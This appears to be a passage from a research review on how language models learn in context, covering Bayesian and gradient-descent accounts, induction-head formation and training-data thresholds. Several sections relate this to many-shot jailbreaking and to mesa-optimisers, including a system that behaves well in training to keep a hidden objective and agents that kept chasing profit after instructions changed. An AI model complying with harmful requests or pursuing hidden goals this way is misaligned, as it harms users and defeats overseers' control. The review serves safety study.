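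Either way, the estimate would apply only to the kind of prompt the tester used. A differently worded prompt, or another jailbreak added to the demonstrations, could start from a different b and reach the turning point much sooner. The published tests also used one-word answers, and nobody has shown that the equation predicts when a model will write several paragraphs in response to a harmful request.

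### Does a good fit mean the model follows Bayes' rule?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the theory without fitting a curve. Suppose a model is given the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts the next patient's result. It then generates results for several more patients, adds them to the prompt, and predicts again. The generated results contain no new information, so on average the prediction should stay the same. This is the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner that treats the order of the data as irrelevant has it.

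In some of Falck and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated the martingale property, a requirement of Bayesian learning. The models' predictions stayed stable over short runs of data they had generated themselves but drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

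Their result rules out any version of the theory in which the order of demonstrations makes no difference, and Dai and Patel's finding that order affects compliance also counts against it. A version in which order matters is still possible. A learner that expects the subject of a text to change can give recent examples more weight and still follow Bayes' rule, and the hidden Markov models in Xie and colleagues' proof do take order into account. But Arora and Bigelow's equations belong to the version that ignores order, because they contain only the number of demonstrations. They may describe averages over many orderings well and still fail on a particular prompt.

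Newer studies also find that models' behaviour is only sometimes Bayesian. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on information in a prompt. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights on evidence presented over several turns of conversation. Larger models combined the evidence better, and their updates occasionally matched the correct ones.

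Even if the belief equation fitted a model's behaviour perfectly, the fit would not identify the circuit that produces it. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which 16 unrelated words are arranged on a grid or around a ring. The prompt lists the words that a random walk passes through, and the model has to continue with a neighbour of the current word. Llama 3.1 8B improves abruptly as the list grows, and a version of the belief equation fits this improvement. But they also cite Andy Arditi's argument that induction heads could produce the same improvement just by copying what followed the current word earlier in the list.

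To distinguish copying from inferring the overall layout, the researchers mixed walks from a grid and a ring in one prompt. The activations represented both layouts at the same time in separate directions, whereas the researchers would expect pure copying to produce a single blend. They then patched the last token's activation in a late layer from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, which almost fully transferred the preference for grid neighbours. They concluded that the model both copies and infers the overall layout.

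That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. By their numerical measure, the activations matched the ring slightly less closely as the prompt grew, when the match should have improved. They also have not yet disabled individual heads, which would show how much of the behaviour depends on copying.

### Recognising a task versus learning a new one

The theory described so far assumes that the model already has the right concept. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task and applies what it learned about that task in pretraining, while in task learning it picks up a new link between inputs and answers.

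One study separated task recognition from task learning on 16 classification datasets by changing the answers in the demonstrations. When the answers were random, the pairs no longer contained a rule, so the model could only recognise the task. When the labels were arbitrary numbers, reassigned for every prompt, and the prompt didn't describe the task, the model could only learn it from the demonstrations.

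Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, could recognise tasks. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, it scored about 10 points above guessing. Recognition hardly improved with larger models or longer prompts, but the ability to learn a task from the demonstrations improved with both. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models tested did as well when arbitrary numbers replaced the real labels. This helps to explain why Min and colleagues found that wrong labels hardly mattered, while Wei and colleagues found that large models followed flipped ones.

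The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was correlated with worse in-context learning.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, 2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for recognising a task and for learning one. They scored each head for recognition by how strongly its output pointed towards the possible answers as a group, and for learning by how far its output favoured the correct answer over the others. They then disabled the top 3% of heads on each score in Llama 3 8B, on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt.

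Disabling the recognition heads cut the share of responses that were one of the possible answers from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the learning heads cut that share by only about 10%, but accuracy dropped by about 30%, because the model still answered "positive" or "negative" but chose between them less accurately. When the letters in the demonstrations' texts were scrambled, which left no rule to learn, disabling the learning heads did almost no harm.

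Induction heads overlapped heavily with the recognition heads, and disabling the induction heads did similar damage. Losing the shared heads may have caused that damage, as it did in Yin and Steinhardt's first round of ablations.

Which kind of head mattered more depended on the task. Yang and colleagues added the summed outputs of each kind to the activations of a model that had seen no demonstrations. On classification, the recognition heads' outputs restored most of the accuracy. When the model had to write film reviews, which are closer to what a harmful request calls for, the learning heads' outputs helped more.

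The two functions that the experiment separates differ slightly from those Pan and colleagues described. For Yang and colleagues, recognition means finding the set of possible answers. A head that picks "positive" because the model learned to identify praise in pretraining would count as a learning head, even if the model learned nothing from the demonstrations. The division between the heads therefore doesn't show which part of a model's performance comes from pretraining and which comes from the prompt.

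Learning new links between inputs and labels is the hardest case for the view that demonstrations only select a concept. Xie and colleagues' small models failed on concepts missing from their training text, while large language models can use labels newly assigned at random. Perhaps the large models have more abstract concepts, such as "each group has a label, and the examples show which". Pan and colleagues accept that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition.

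If concepts can be that abstract, however, researchers can explain almost any success as recognition after the fact. The theory is testable only if they can say in advance which concepts a model has. They can do that for a model trained on GINC, but not for one trained on much of the internet.

Recognition may be enough to explain many-shot jailbreaking. Pretraining text contains many people who answer dangerous questions, insult others or boast about manipulating them, so the demonstrations need only make such a character more probable. But if a rule appears nowhere in pretraining, the model would have to work it out from the prompt. This possibility motivates the rival view that the model does something like gradient descent on its demonstrations.

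## Does the model run a learning algorithm of its own?

On the rival view, the prompt serves as a small training set. The weights stay fixed, but the model computes its answer by running a learning algorithm that fits a temporary model to the demonstrations and applies it to the final question. The algorithm usually proposed is gradient descent, which developers also use to train the network. There is strong evidence that transformers can do this, good evidence that small transformers trained on artificial problems do something like it, and weak evidence that language models do it.

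### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Suppose a prompt contains two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The rule is "double it", so the right answer is 6. A learner could fit the temporary model "answer = w × input", with w starting at 0 and the error measured by:

loss = ½ × [(w × 1 − 2)² + (w × 2 − 4)²]

Gradient descent moves w against the slope of the loss. Each pair contributes (w × input − answer) × input to the slope. At w = 0, this is −2 for the first pair and −8 for the second, for a total of −10. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, and the prediction for 3 is 3.0.

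An attention head can reach the same number without ever calculating w. It scores each pair by multiplying the pair's input by the query, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies each score by the pair's answer and adds up the results:

0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 0.1 × 30 = 3.0

The two methods always give the same result because both add up step size × answer × input × query over the pairs, differing only in the order of multiplication. The match is exact only for linear attention, which skips the usual step of turning attention scores into proportions.

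*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the general proof. It averages the errors over the pairs instead of adding them, which only rescales the step size. More layers can take more steps if each layer replaces the answers with the temporary model's remaining errors (answer minus prediction). With w = 1, the predictions for the two pairs are 1 and 2, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. The next layer adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5, and a second step of gradient descent also gives 4.5.

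Von Oswald and colleagues then trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems. The trained weights closely matched the ones in the proof, apart from a rescaling. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that no single layer of this kind can outperform one step of gradient descent on such problems.

The proof assumes that each token holds both an input and its answer, but a real prompt puts them in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, its first layer learned to combine each input with its answer. Shortly afterward, the model's performance jumped to match one step of gradient descent. A previous-token head combines tokens in a similar way in an induction circuit, and the researchers suggest that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent in context.

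The sum can also be read more simply, as a weighted vote. The head adds up the earlier answers and gives more weight to those whose inputs match the query. For a single layer, the arithmetic is the same as for a step of learning.

### Which algorithm do trained transformers learn?

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent or a step of ridge regression, a method that fits a line while keeping its weights small. They then trained transformers of different depths on regression problems with eight inputs. One-layer models behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Models with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which gives the exact best fit.

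With noisy data, the trained models behaved like ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty for that amount of noise. The learning-algorithm view and the Bayesian view are therefore compatible here, because a network can compute the Bayesian answer by running a regression algorithm.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities out of the model's activations. From about layer 7, the probes could recover a simple quantity needed to calculate the least-squares weights, and from about layer 12, they could recover the weights themselves. We would expect this order if the model were solving the problem in stages. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and they did not alter the encoded weights to see whether the answers changed.

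In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that gradient descent is too slow to be the algorithm the model runs. They compared the predictions available at successive layers with successive steps of gradient descent and of iterative Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss.

The number pairs show the difference. The exact solution is w = 10 ÷ 5, where 10 is the sum of input × answer and 5 is the sum of the squared inputs. Iterative Newton's method avoids the division by improving an estimate m of 1/5, with the rule new m = 2m − 5m². If m starts at 0.1, the predictions for the query 3 are:

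| Step | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 5 | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the right answer. Gradient descent would need 16 steps to get as close as Newton's method gets in five.

In Fu and colleagues' transformers, each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The transformers also handled inputs that varied far more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent badly. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that transformers can also approximate Newton-type methods for logistic regression, but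 it did not show that training produces transformers that do so.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that their deeper models beat plain gradient descent, and that a variant with a curvature correction described them well. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method. Both groups therefore reject plain gradient descent for deep models, and they disagree mainly about which family the models' algorithm belongs to.

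The algorithm's steps in these studies correspond to layers of the network, not to demonstrations. A model that uses a fast algorithm gets more out of the examples it has, but the convergence rates don't show how its behaviour changes with more examples, so they can't explain the power law for many-shot jailbreaking without further assumptions.

Most of these models had also been trained only on prompts full of regression examples, so it is not very surprising that they learned to do regression. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), the transformers were trained more like language models, to predict the next element of a sequence, and they still developed a gradient-based method that spanned several layers. The sequences were artificial, though, and came from simple systems in which each state follows from the last by a fixed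 rule. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for such a method to emerge in a one-layer linear transformer. When the condition fails, the trained model does not generally perform plain gradient descent.

### Context as a change to the weights

Newer work is not limited to regression. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a prompt affects a transformer block (an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer) exactly as a change to the feedforward weights would.

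The derivation is short. Let W be the first weight matrix of the feedforward layer. Let a be the attention layer's output for the final token when the demonstrations are absent, and let b be its output when they are present. The feedforward layer begins by multiplying its input by W, so the demonstrations change the result from Wa to Wb. The aim is to find a change M to the weights that has the same effect without the demonstrations:

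(W + M)a = Wb, which means Ma = W(b − a)

One solution is:

M = W(b − a)aᵀ ÷ (aᵀa)

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and aᵀa is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying M by a produces aᵀa in the numerator, which cancels the denominator and leaves W(b − a), as required. This works whenever a is not zero. M is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. Many other matrices would also work, but Dherin and colleagues proved that this one is the smallest.

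For example, let W have the single row (2, 1), with a = (1, 1) and b = (3, 0). Then Wa is 3 and Wb is 6, and the formula gives M = (1.5, 1.5). The changed weights are (3.5, 2.5), and multiplying them by a gives 6.

In a real transformer, the attention layer's output also bypasses the feedforward layer and goes straight into the residual stream. This requires a second correction, which Dherin and colleagues made by changing a bias, a constant that the feedforward layer adds at the end. Many current models have no such bias.

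Two papers extended the result in late 2025. Innocenti and Achour (*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, 2025) proved it for every token position, for blocks beyond the first, and for a more realistic arrangement of layers. They checked it on a five-layer transformer trained on regression. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, 2025) extended it to whole networks of the kinds used in Gemma, Llama and mixture-of-experts models (which activate only some of their feedforward components for each token). In models without the constant, they changed other weights at the end of the feedforward layer instead.

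Goldwaser and colleagues also tried the method on real language models. In one test, they prompted Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and changed the weights to compensate, recalculating the changes before every new token. At high numerical precision, the altered model chose the same tokens as the original model had with the prompt. At lower precision, it agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and on 100% with a more stable version of the formula. The method also worked for a prompt containing an image and for a Falcon model.

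### Does the identity show that the model is learning?

The identity is exact, but it isn't evidence of learning, because it holds whether the prompt is a list of demonstrations, a shopping list or a string of random characters. It also holds for an untrained network with random weights. Goldwaser and colleagues say that the identity does not imply that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm when it runs.

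Dherin and colleagues also wrote the changes as gradient descent. Each token of the prompt moves the equivalent weights a little, and each move is a gradient step on some loss. They acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written this way. For example, a single weight might move from 1 to 5 and then to 2. With a step size of 1, the first move is gradient descent on the loss −4w and the second is gradient descent on the loss 3w. Anyone who can choose a new loss after each move can describe any path as gradient descent, even one that doesn't lead to useful weights.

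Checking whether the altered weights do better on the task doesn't help either, because it only measures in-context learning in another way. The altered model gives the same outputs as the prompted one, so its loss falls exactly when the demonstrations improve the answers.

Dherin and colleagues do have some evidence beyond the identity. They fine-tuned a transformer on the regression examples they had put in its prompt. The fine-tuning and the implicit changes reduced the error in similar ways and moved the weights in similar directions, which an arbitrary sequence of changes would not do. When they replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, the identity still held but the implicit changes did not settle as the prompt grew. These results suggest that the changes track a useful objective in transformers trained on regression, which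 the earlier studies had already made plausible.

The changes also differ from ordinary fine-tuning in that they depend on the token being processed. M contains both a and b, so M changes with each new question. Dherin and colleagues approximated the separate changes with a single fixed one, and for a one-layer regression model the approximation improved as they fitted it to more queries, up to 100. Calling many-shot jailbreaking a kind of fine-tuning is only an analogy until a similar approximation works for refusals.

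### Do pretrained language models use gradient descent?

*From Words to Numbers* (2024) tested pretrained models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 on regression problems given as examples in the prompt, and calls them capable regressors. It also says that the extent to which such models use gradient descent is debated.

The most direct challenge is *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023). Shen and colleagues argue that researchers had shown that some set of weights lets a transformer simulate gradient descent, but then wrote as if ordinary pretraining produces such weights. They offer three kinds of evidence against that assumption.

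They first looked at the weights. If the simplest published construction were scaled up to LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in certain attention matrices would be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This is the weakest of their arguments, because the same calculation can be spread across many entries if the model represents its inputs along different directions. Von Oswald and colleagues had noted that their construction is not unique.

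Changing the order of the demonstrations is a better test. Gradient descent on a whole batch ignores order because it adds up the contributions of all the examples. Shen and colleagues put eight demonstrations into ten orders and measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more than when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same examples, even with methods that process examples one at a time and so depend on order. This rules out batch gradient descent as a full description of what the model does, though some other order-dependent algorithm could still fit.

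Finally, Shen and colleagues compared the results of prompting and fine-tuning, using one to eight demonstrations from four classification datasets. Prompting was generally more accurate, and the two methods favoured different tokens. On a news classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. The difference in tokens is hard to interpret, because models fine-tuned with different settings also disagreed with each other. Low agreement might mean that the prompted model is not using gradient descent, or only that it is using a different step size or number of steps. The researchers also could not test every part of the network that might contain a temporary model, so they tested the most likely parts. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

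*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the main positive evidence from language models, a report by Damai Dai and colleagues that demonstrations and fine-tuning change a model's activations in similar ways. Deutch and colleagues found that the similarity measure was flawed because two unrelated random changes could score 0.25 if they were large enough. They corrected the measure and added a comparison with untrained networks, which cannot learn in context.

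On four of five datasets, the untrained networks scored at least as high as the trained model. On sentences from film reviews, the untrained networks scored 0.09 and the trained model 0.05. A second measure, based on attention patterns, gave the theory more support, with the trained model clearly ahead on three of the five datasets. But a similarity that appears without training can't be a sign of a learned algorithm.

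Deutch and colleagues also point out that in-context learning and fine-tuning differ in how information flows. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on later layers, because the error is measured after the last layer. A version of gradient descent that updates each layer from its own output matched in-context learning better, but the average of the corrected measure was still low, rising from 0.10 to 0.17.

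These objections mostly concern the claim that a prompt acts like fine-tuning of the whole model. They do not rule out the more modest idea from the regression studies, that the network fits a small temporary model in its activations. Nobody has found such a temporary model in a language model answering ordinary questions.

Later work has extended the argument but not settled it. The weight-change papers removed the restriction to linear attention and studied real language models, but the comparison with fine-tuning still comes from regression. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) tries to make gradient descent on a model behave more like in-context learning, which there would be little reason to do if the two were already the same.

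### Why a learned optimiser would matter for safety

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Hubinger and colleagues were worried that when developers use an optimiser, usually gradient descent, to find weights that do well on a training objective, those weights might themselves implement an optimiser. This inner optimiser would search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on its own objective. Developers choose the training objective, but training selects the inner objective only indirectly, by how well the system behaves.

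The two objectives can favour the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. Suppose a system is trained to find the exits of mazes in which every exit is green. It may learn to seek exits or to seek green things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a new maze with a green wall and a grey exit, a system that seeks green things would navigate skilfully to the wall. Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse case, in which a system understands the training objective and behaves well during training to preserve its own objective.

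If in-context learning were mesa-optimisation of this kind, the model could use information in every new prompt to pursue a hidden objective after the developers had finished testing.

The regression results do not show anything like this. In von Oswald and colleagues' 2023 models, the inner objective is the squared error in predicting the next element of the sequence, which is almost the same as the training objective. The inner optimiser adjusts the weights of a small linear model, and those weights vanish when the sequence ends. It does not choose between actions or evaluate their consequences. The loss may not be represented anywhere in the network. In the example with two number pairs, the attention head multiplied and added, and the loss appeared only in the explanation of those operations.

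A learned algorithm can fail badly outside its training conditions even when it has the right objective. If the numbers in the example were ten times larger, with pairs (10, 20) and (20, 40) and a query of 30, one step of size 0.1 would predict 3,000 instead of 60. Von Oswald and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in 2022, when their trained layers and gradient descent got worse together on inputs outside the training range. Hubinger and colleagues feared a different failure, in which a model competently pursues the wrong objective.

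To show that a language model has an objective in the worrying sense, researchers would have to find where the model represents it and show that changing that representation redirects the model's choices across many different tasks. The regression studies probed for the temporary weights, not for an objective. The agents that kept pursuing profit after their instructions changed are somewhat closer evidence, because they were at least choosing actions. But imitation of their own earlier behaviour explains that result just as well as a lasting goal does.

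Many-shot jailbreaking does not depend on whether the model runs a learning algorithm of its own. A model that fits whatever pattern its prompt contains will also fit a pattern of compliance with harmful requests, even if it has no aim beyond predicting the next token.

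## What in training decides how a model learns from its prompt?

If a model will fit almost any pattern in its prompt, developers might try to train models that do so less readily, or only for some patterns. Anwar and colleagues hoped that a better understanding of training would make this possible. Experiments on small transformers and artificial data now explain fairly well when in-context learning appears and when it fades. Evidence from language models is more limited and mostly concerns copying.

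### Memorising the answer or reading it from the context

With some training data, a model can do well by using its context but doesn't have to. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy the label from the context instead.

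The researchers then tested the two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they used unseen characters with randomly assigned labels, which a model could work out only from the context. To test memory, they used familiar characters that were missing from the context. Models learned more in context and memorised less when a larger share of the training sequences was bursty, when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, when each character had several possible labels, and when the drawings of each character were more varied.

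Most of these models were good at only one of the two abilities. They had both when a few characters in the training data were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in natural language. Natural text is also bursty. For example, an unusual name may appear ten times in one article and nowhere else. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not learn in context. LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, did in Xie and colleagues' experiments, so whether a network needs attention heads to learn in context seems to depend on the task.

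The number of tasks matters in a similar way. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems and varied the number of different problems in the training data. With up to 64 problems, the model behaved like a Bayesian learner whose prior covers only those problems, and it did badly on new ones. With many more, its predictions came close to those of ridge regression, which works for any problem of this type.

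The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 different training problems. Below it, training on more examples of the same problems made the model rely more on those problems, while above it, the extra examples made the model better at new ones. This counts against a strict version of the theory that models only recognise tasks from pretraining, because a perfect Bayesian learner would have kept to the problems seen in training. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while larger models had a higher threshold.

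In-context learning can also disappear as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on the character task for up to 50 million steps, whereas Chan and colleagues had stopped at 500,000. In-context learning appeared and then faded, even though the training loss kept falling. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. Using more characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

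A follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), examined what replaced in-context learning after it faded in a two-layer model. The model had memorised the labels but still used the context, giving a memorised label only if that label appeared there. Its second-layer induction heads hardly changed, but the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. In-context learning lasted when the context contained exactly the same drawing as the question, rather than another drawing of the same character.

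### Four strategies in one small transformer

These results left two explanations for the threshold in task diversity. A model might lack the capacity to memorise, or it might learn to use the context before it has time to memorise. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found evidence for both, at different levels of diversity.

They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and a table of the probabilities of moving between them. The researchers drew K tables at random, trained a model on sequences from those K chains only, and tested it on both those chains and new ones.

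A two-letter version shows why a model's performance in training is a poor guide to how it will handle a new source. Suppose the training data come from an alternating chain, in which the letter changes 90% of the time, and a sticky chain, in which it stays the same 90% of the time. A memorising model identifies the chain and uses its stored table for that chain. A generalising model counts which letters have followed the current one so far. After a long sequence from the alternating chain that ends in A, both models give B a probability of about 90%.

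A new chain might move to B 90% of the time, whatever the current letter. In 100 transitions, about 10 start from A, and 9 of those lead to B. The generalising model therefore gives B a probability of 90% after an A, which is correct. The memorising model has learned only two chains. Because the letter stays the same in about 82 of the 100 transitions, the model assigns almost all its probability to the sticky chain. After an A, it therefore gives another A a probability of 90%, when the true figure is 10%.

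In this example, a model has to look at pairs of letters, because A and B are equally common in both training chains. With ten states and random tables, the frequencies of single states carry some information too. Gibson and colleagues found four strategies, which differ in whether the model memorises or generalises and whether it uses single states or pairs:

| Strategy | What the model measures | How it predicts the next state |
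|---|---|---|
| Generalising from single states | How often each state occurs | Repeats those frequencies |
| Generalising from pairs | Which states follow which | Uses what has followed the current state |
| Memorising, using single states | How often each state occurs | Identifies the chain and uses its stored table |
| Memorising, using pairs | Which states follow which | Identifies the chain and uses its stored table |

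To find the circuit behind each strategy, the researchers disabled one connection between components at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

- **Generalising from single states:** the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and a feedforward layer turns the average into a prediction. The current state plays almost no part.
- **Memorising, using single states:** the first attention layer computes the same average, and the feedforward layers combine it with the current state to retrieve a stored table.
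- **Generalising from pairs:** the model uses an induction circuit. Its second-layer head averages over everything that followed the current state earlier, instead of copying a single token.
- **Memorising, using pairs:** the first attention layer looks up the previous state, and a feedforward layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states. The second attention layer averages these codes, and the last feedforward layer combines the average with the current state to make a prediction.

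The average in the last circuit is a task vector:

task vector = (code of pair 1 + code of pair 2 + … + code of pair n) ÷ n

When Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector for one chain with the vector for a second chain, the model made predictions for the second chain. Hendel and colleagues had seen the same effect in language models but had not identified the circuit that builds the vector. In the small transformers, the vectors mainly encoded which chain was likely, not the transition probabilities.

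This circuit doesn't always memorise, however. A simplified version also generalised to new chains when the training data were diverse enough and the task vector had at least about 100 numbers, one for each entry in the table. Finding a task vector in a model therefore doesn't show whether the model is limited to tasks it was trained on.

### Why there are two thresholds

Every model began by generalising from single states. What it did next depended on the number of chains:

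| Number of chains (K) | What the model did next |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorised, using single states at first and gradually pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Suddenly began generalising from pairs, and memorised later |
| Above about 7,000 | Began generalising from pairs and, by extrapolation, would never switch |

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) attributes the threshold at 94 to learning speed. Nguyen and Reddy gave a one-layer transformer 100 labelled items and asked it to label one of them again. In their simplified model, the feedforward layers memorise labels, the attention head finds the matching item in the context, and the network adds their outputs. Both parts learn from the same errors, so as the feedforward layers memorise more labels, fewer errors remain for the attention head to learn from.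 If memorising finishes first, the head never learns to use the context.

Nguyen and Reddy measured how long the feedforward layers took to memorise K items, and found that it grew as K^0.7. Their theory has the attention head's learning time growing in proportion to N, the number of items in the context. The threshold is where the two times are equal:

K^0.7 ∝ N, so K ∝ N^(1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ N^1.43

In the trained transformers, the number of items needed for in-context learning grew as the context length raised to the power of about 1.41. Doubling the context length therefore multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.7.

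Near the threshold, chance decides whether a model learns to use its context. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 models that differed only in their random seeds. Some learned to use the context fairly early, others never did, and few fell in between. Two models trained the same way could therefore respond quite differently to the same prompt, although a large language model may be far from such a threshold.

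Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by slowing the learning of the induction circuit without changing what the network could compute. The threshold roughly doubled, whereas a threshold set by a limit on storage would not have moved. When they instead sped up memorisation, by giving the last feedforward layer the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

The upper threshold of 7,000 seems to depend on the model's capacity. In the simplified circuit, the threshold rose steeply with the length of the task vector, and removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the vector cut it by a factor of ten. This fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that larger models need more diverse data before they generalise. Between the two thresholds, the time a model spent generalising before it memorised grew roughly as 1 ÷ (7,000 − K)², so halving the distance to the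 upper threshold made that time about four times as long. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

The two thresholds may also explain why in-context learning fades. Between them, the model first learns to use the context, but memorising eventually gives a lower training loss. In Nguyen and Reddy's account, the attention head then contributes little, and a penalty on its weights shrinks them away. Singh and colleagues, however, had found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, preserved in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that the net effect is hard to predict because a penalty on the whole network affects both the memorising and the generalising parts.

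### How long does an induction head take to form?

If generalising has to outpace memorising, it matters how long the induction circuit takes to form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified two-layer transformer this time grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs in the context.

The parts of the circuit form in the reverse of the order in which the model uses them:

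1. The output layer learns to pass on what the second attention layer retrieves. Attention is still spread evenly, so the correct label makes up only about 1/N of the signal, and this step takes time proportional to N.
2. The second attention layer learns to match the question to the right label. It relies on a faint trace of each item that the untrained first layer has mixed into the label's activation. That trace is also proportional to 1/N, so the learning signal is proportional to 1/N² and the step takes time proportional to N².
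3. The first attention layer learns to attend to the previous token. By now the rest of the circuit works, so this happens quickly.

The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, the inputs don't overlap, the question always concerns the last pair, and training changes only three quantities in the network. Muşat and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that bursty data may help by bringing related items closer together, which would in effect shorten the context.

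Other set-ups give different rates, and in natural text the effect of context length is reversed. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula to language models:

training steps until induction heads form ∝ 1 ÷ (batch size^0.37 × context length^0.62)

Batch size is the number of sequences the model processes in each step. The formula held for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. The table shows what each result implies if developers double the length of the training sequences.

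| Study | Training data | Change in the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Item-label pairs, with items and labels in separate tokens | × 4 |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Item-label pairs, with each pair in one token | × 2 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | about × 1.6 |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Natural text | about × 0.65 |

In the artificial tasks, a longer sequence mainly makes the right item harder to find. A longer stretch of natural text also contains more repeated phrases to learn from, and the model sees more tokens per step. In Aoyama and colleagues' formula, doubling the context delays the formation of the heads by about 30%, measured in tokens rather than steps.

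Aoyama and colleagues also used artificial text, based on the word-pair statistics of real English, to identify which kind of repetition matters. Whether induction heads form depends on how often a token reappears and how reliably the same token follows it again. By their fitted boundary, induction heads need a reliability of about 37% to form if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% if only 1% are. Reliability had more than twice as much influence as frequency.

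### What carries over to language models?

Natural text has the features that promote in-context learning in the small experiments, including bursts, many rare words and a huge variety of sources. It is therefore unsurprising that language models learn in context, but these features do not show where the models stand relative to either threshold. Nobody can count the "chains" in a web-scale dataset. Nguyen and Reddy also point out that natural tasks often have no clear line between memorising and generalising. Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning fade when they replaced the drawings with token representations from LLaMA models, but the task was still artificial labelling, so the result is not evidence that a language model would lose the ability with longer training.

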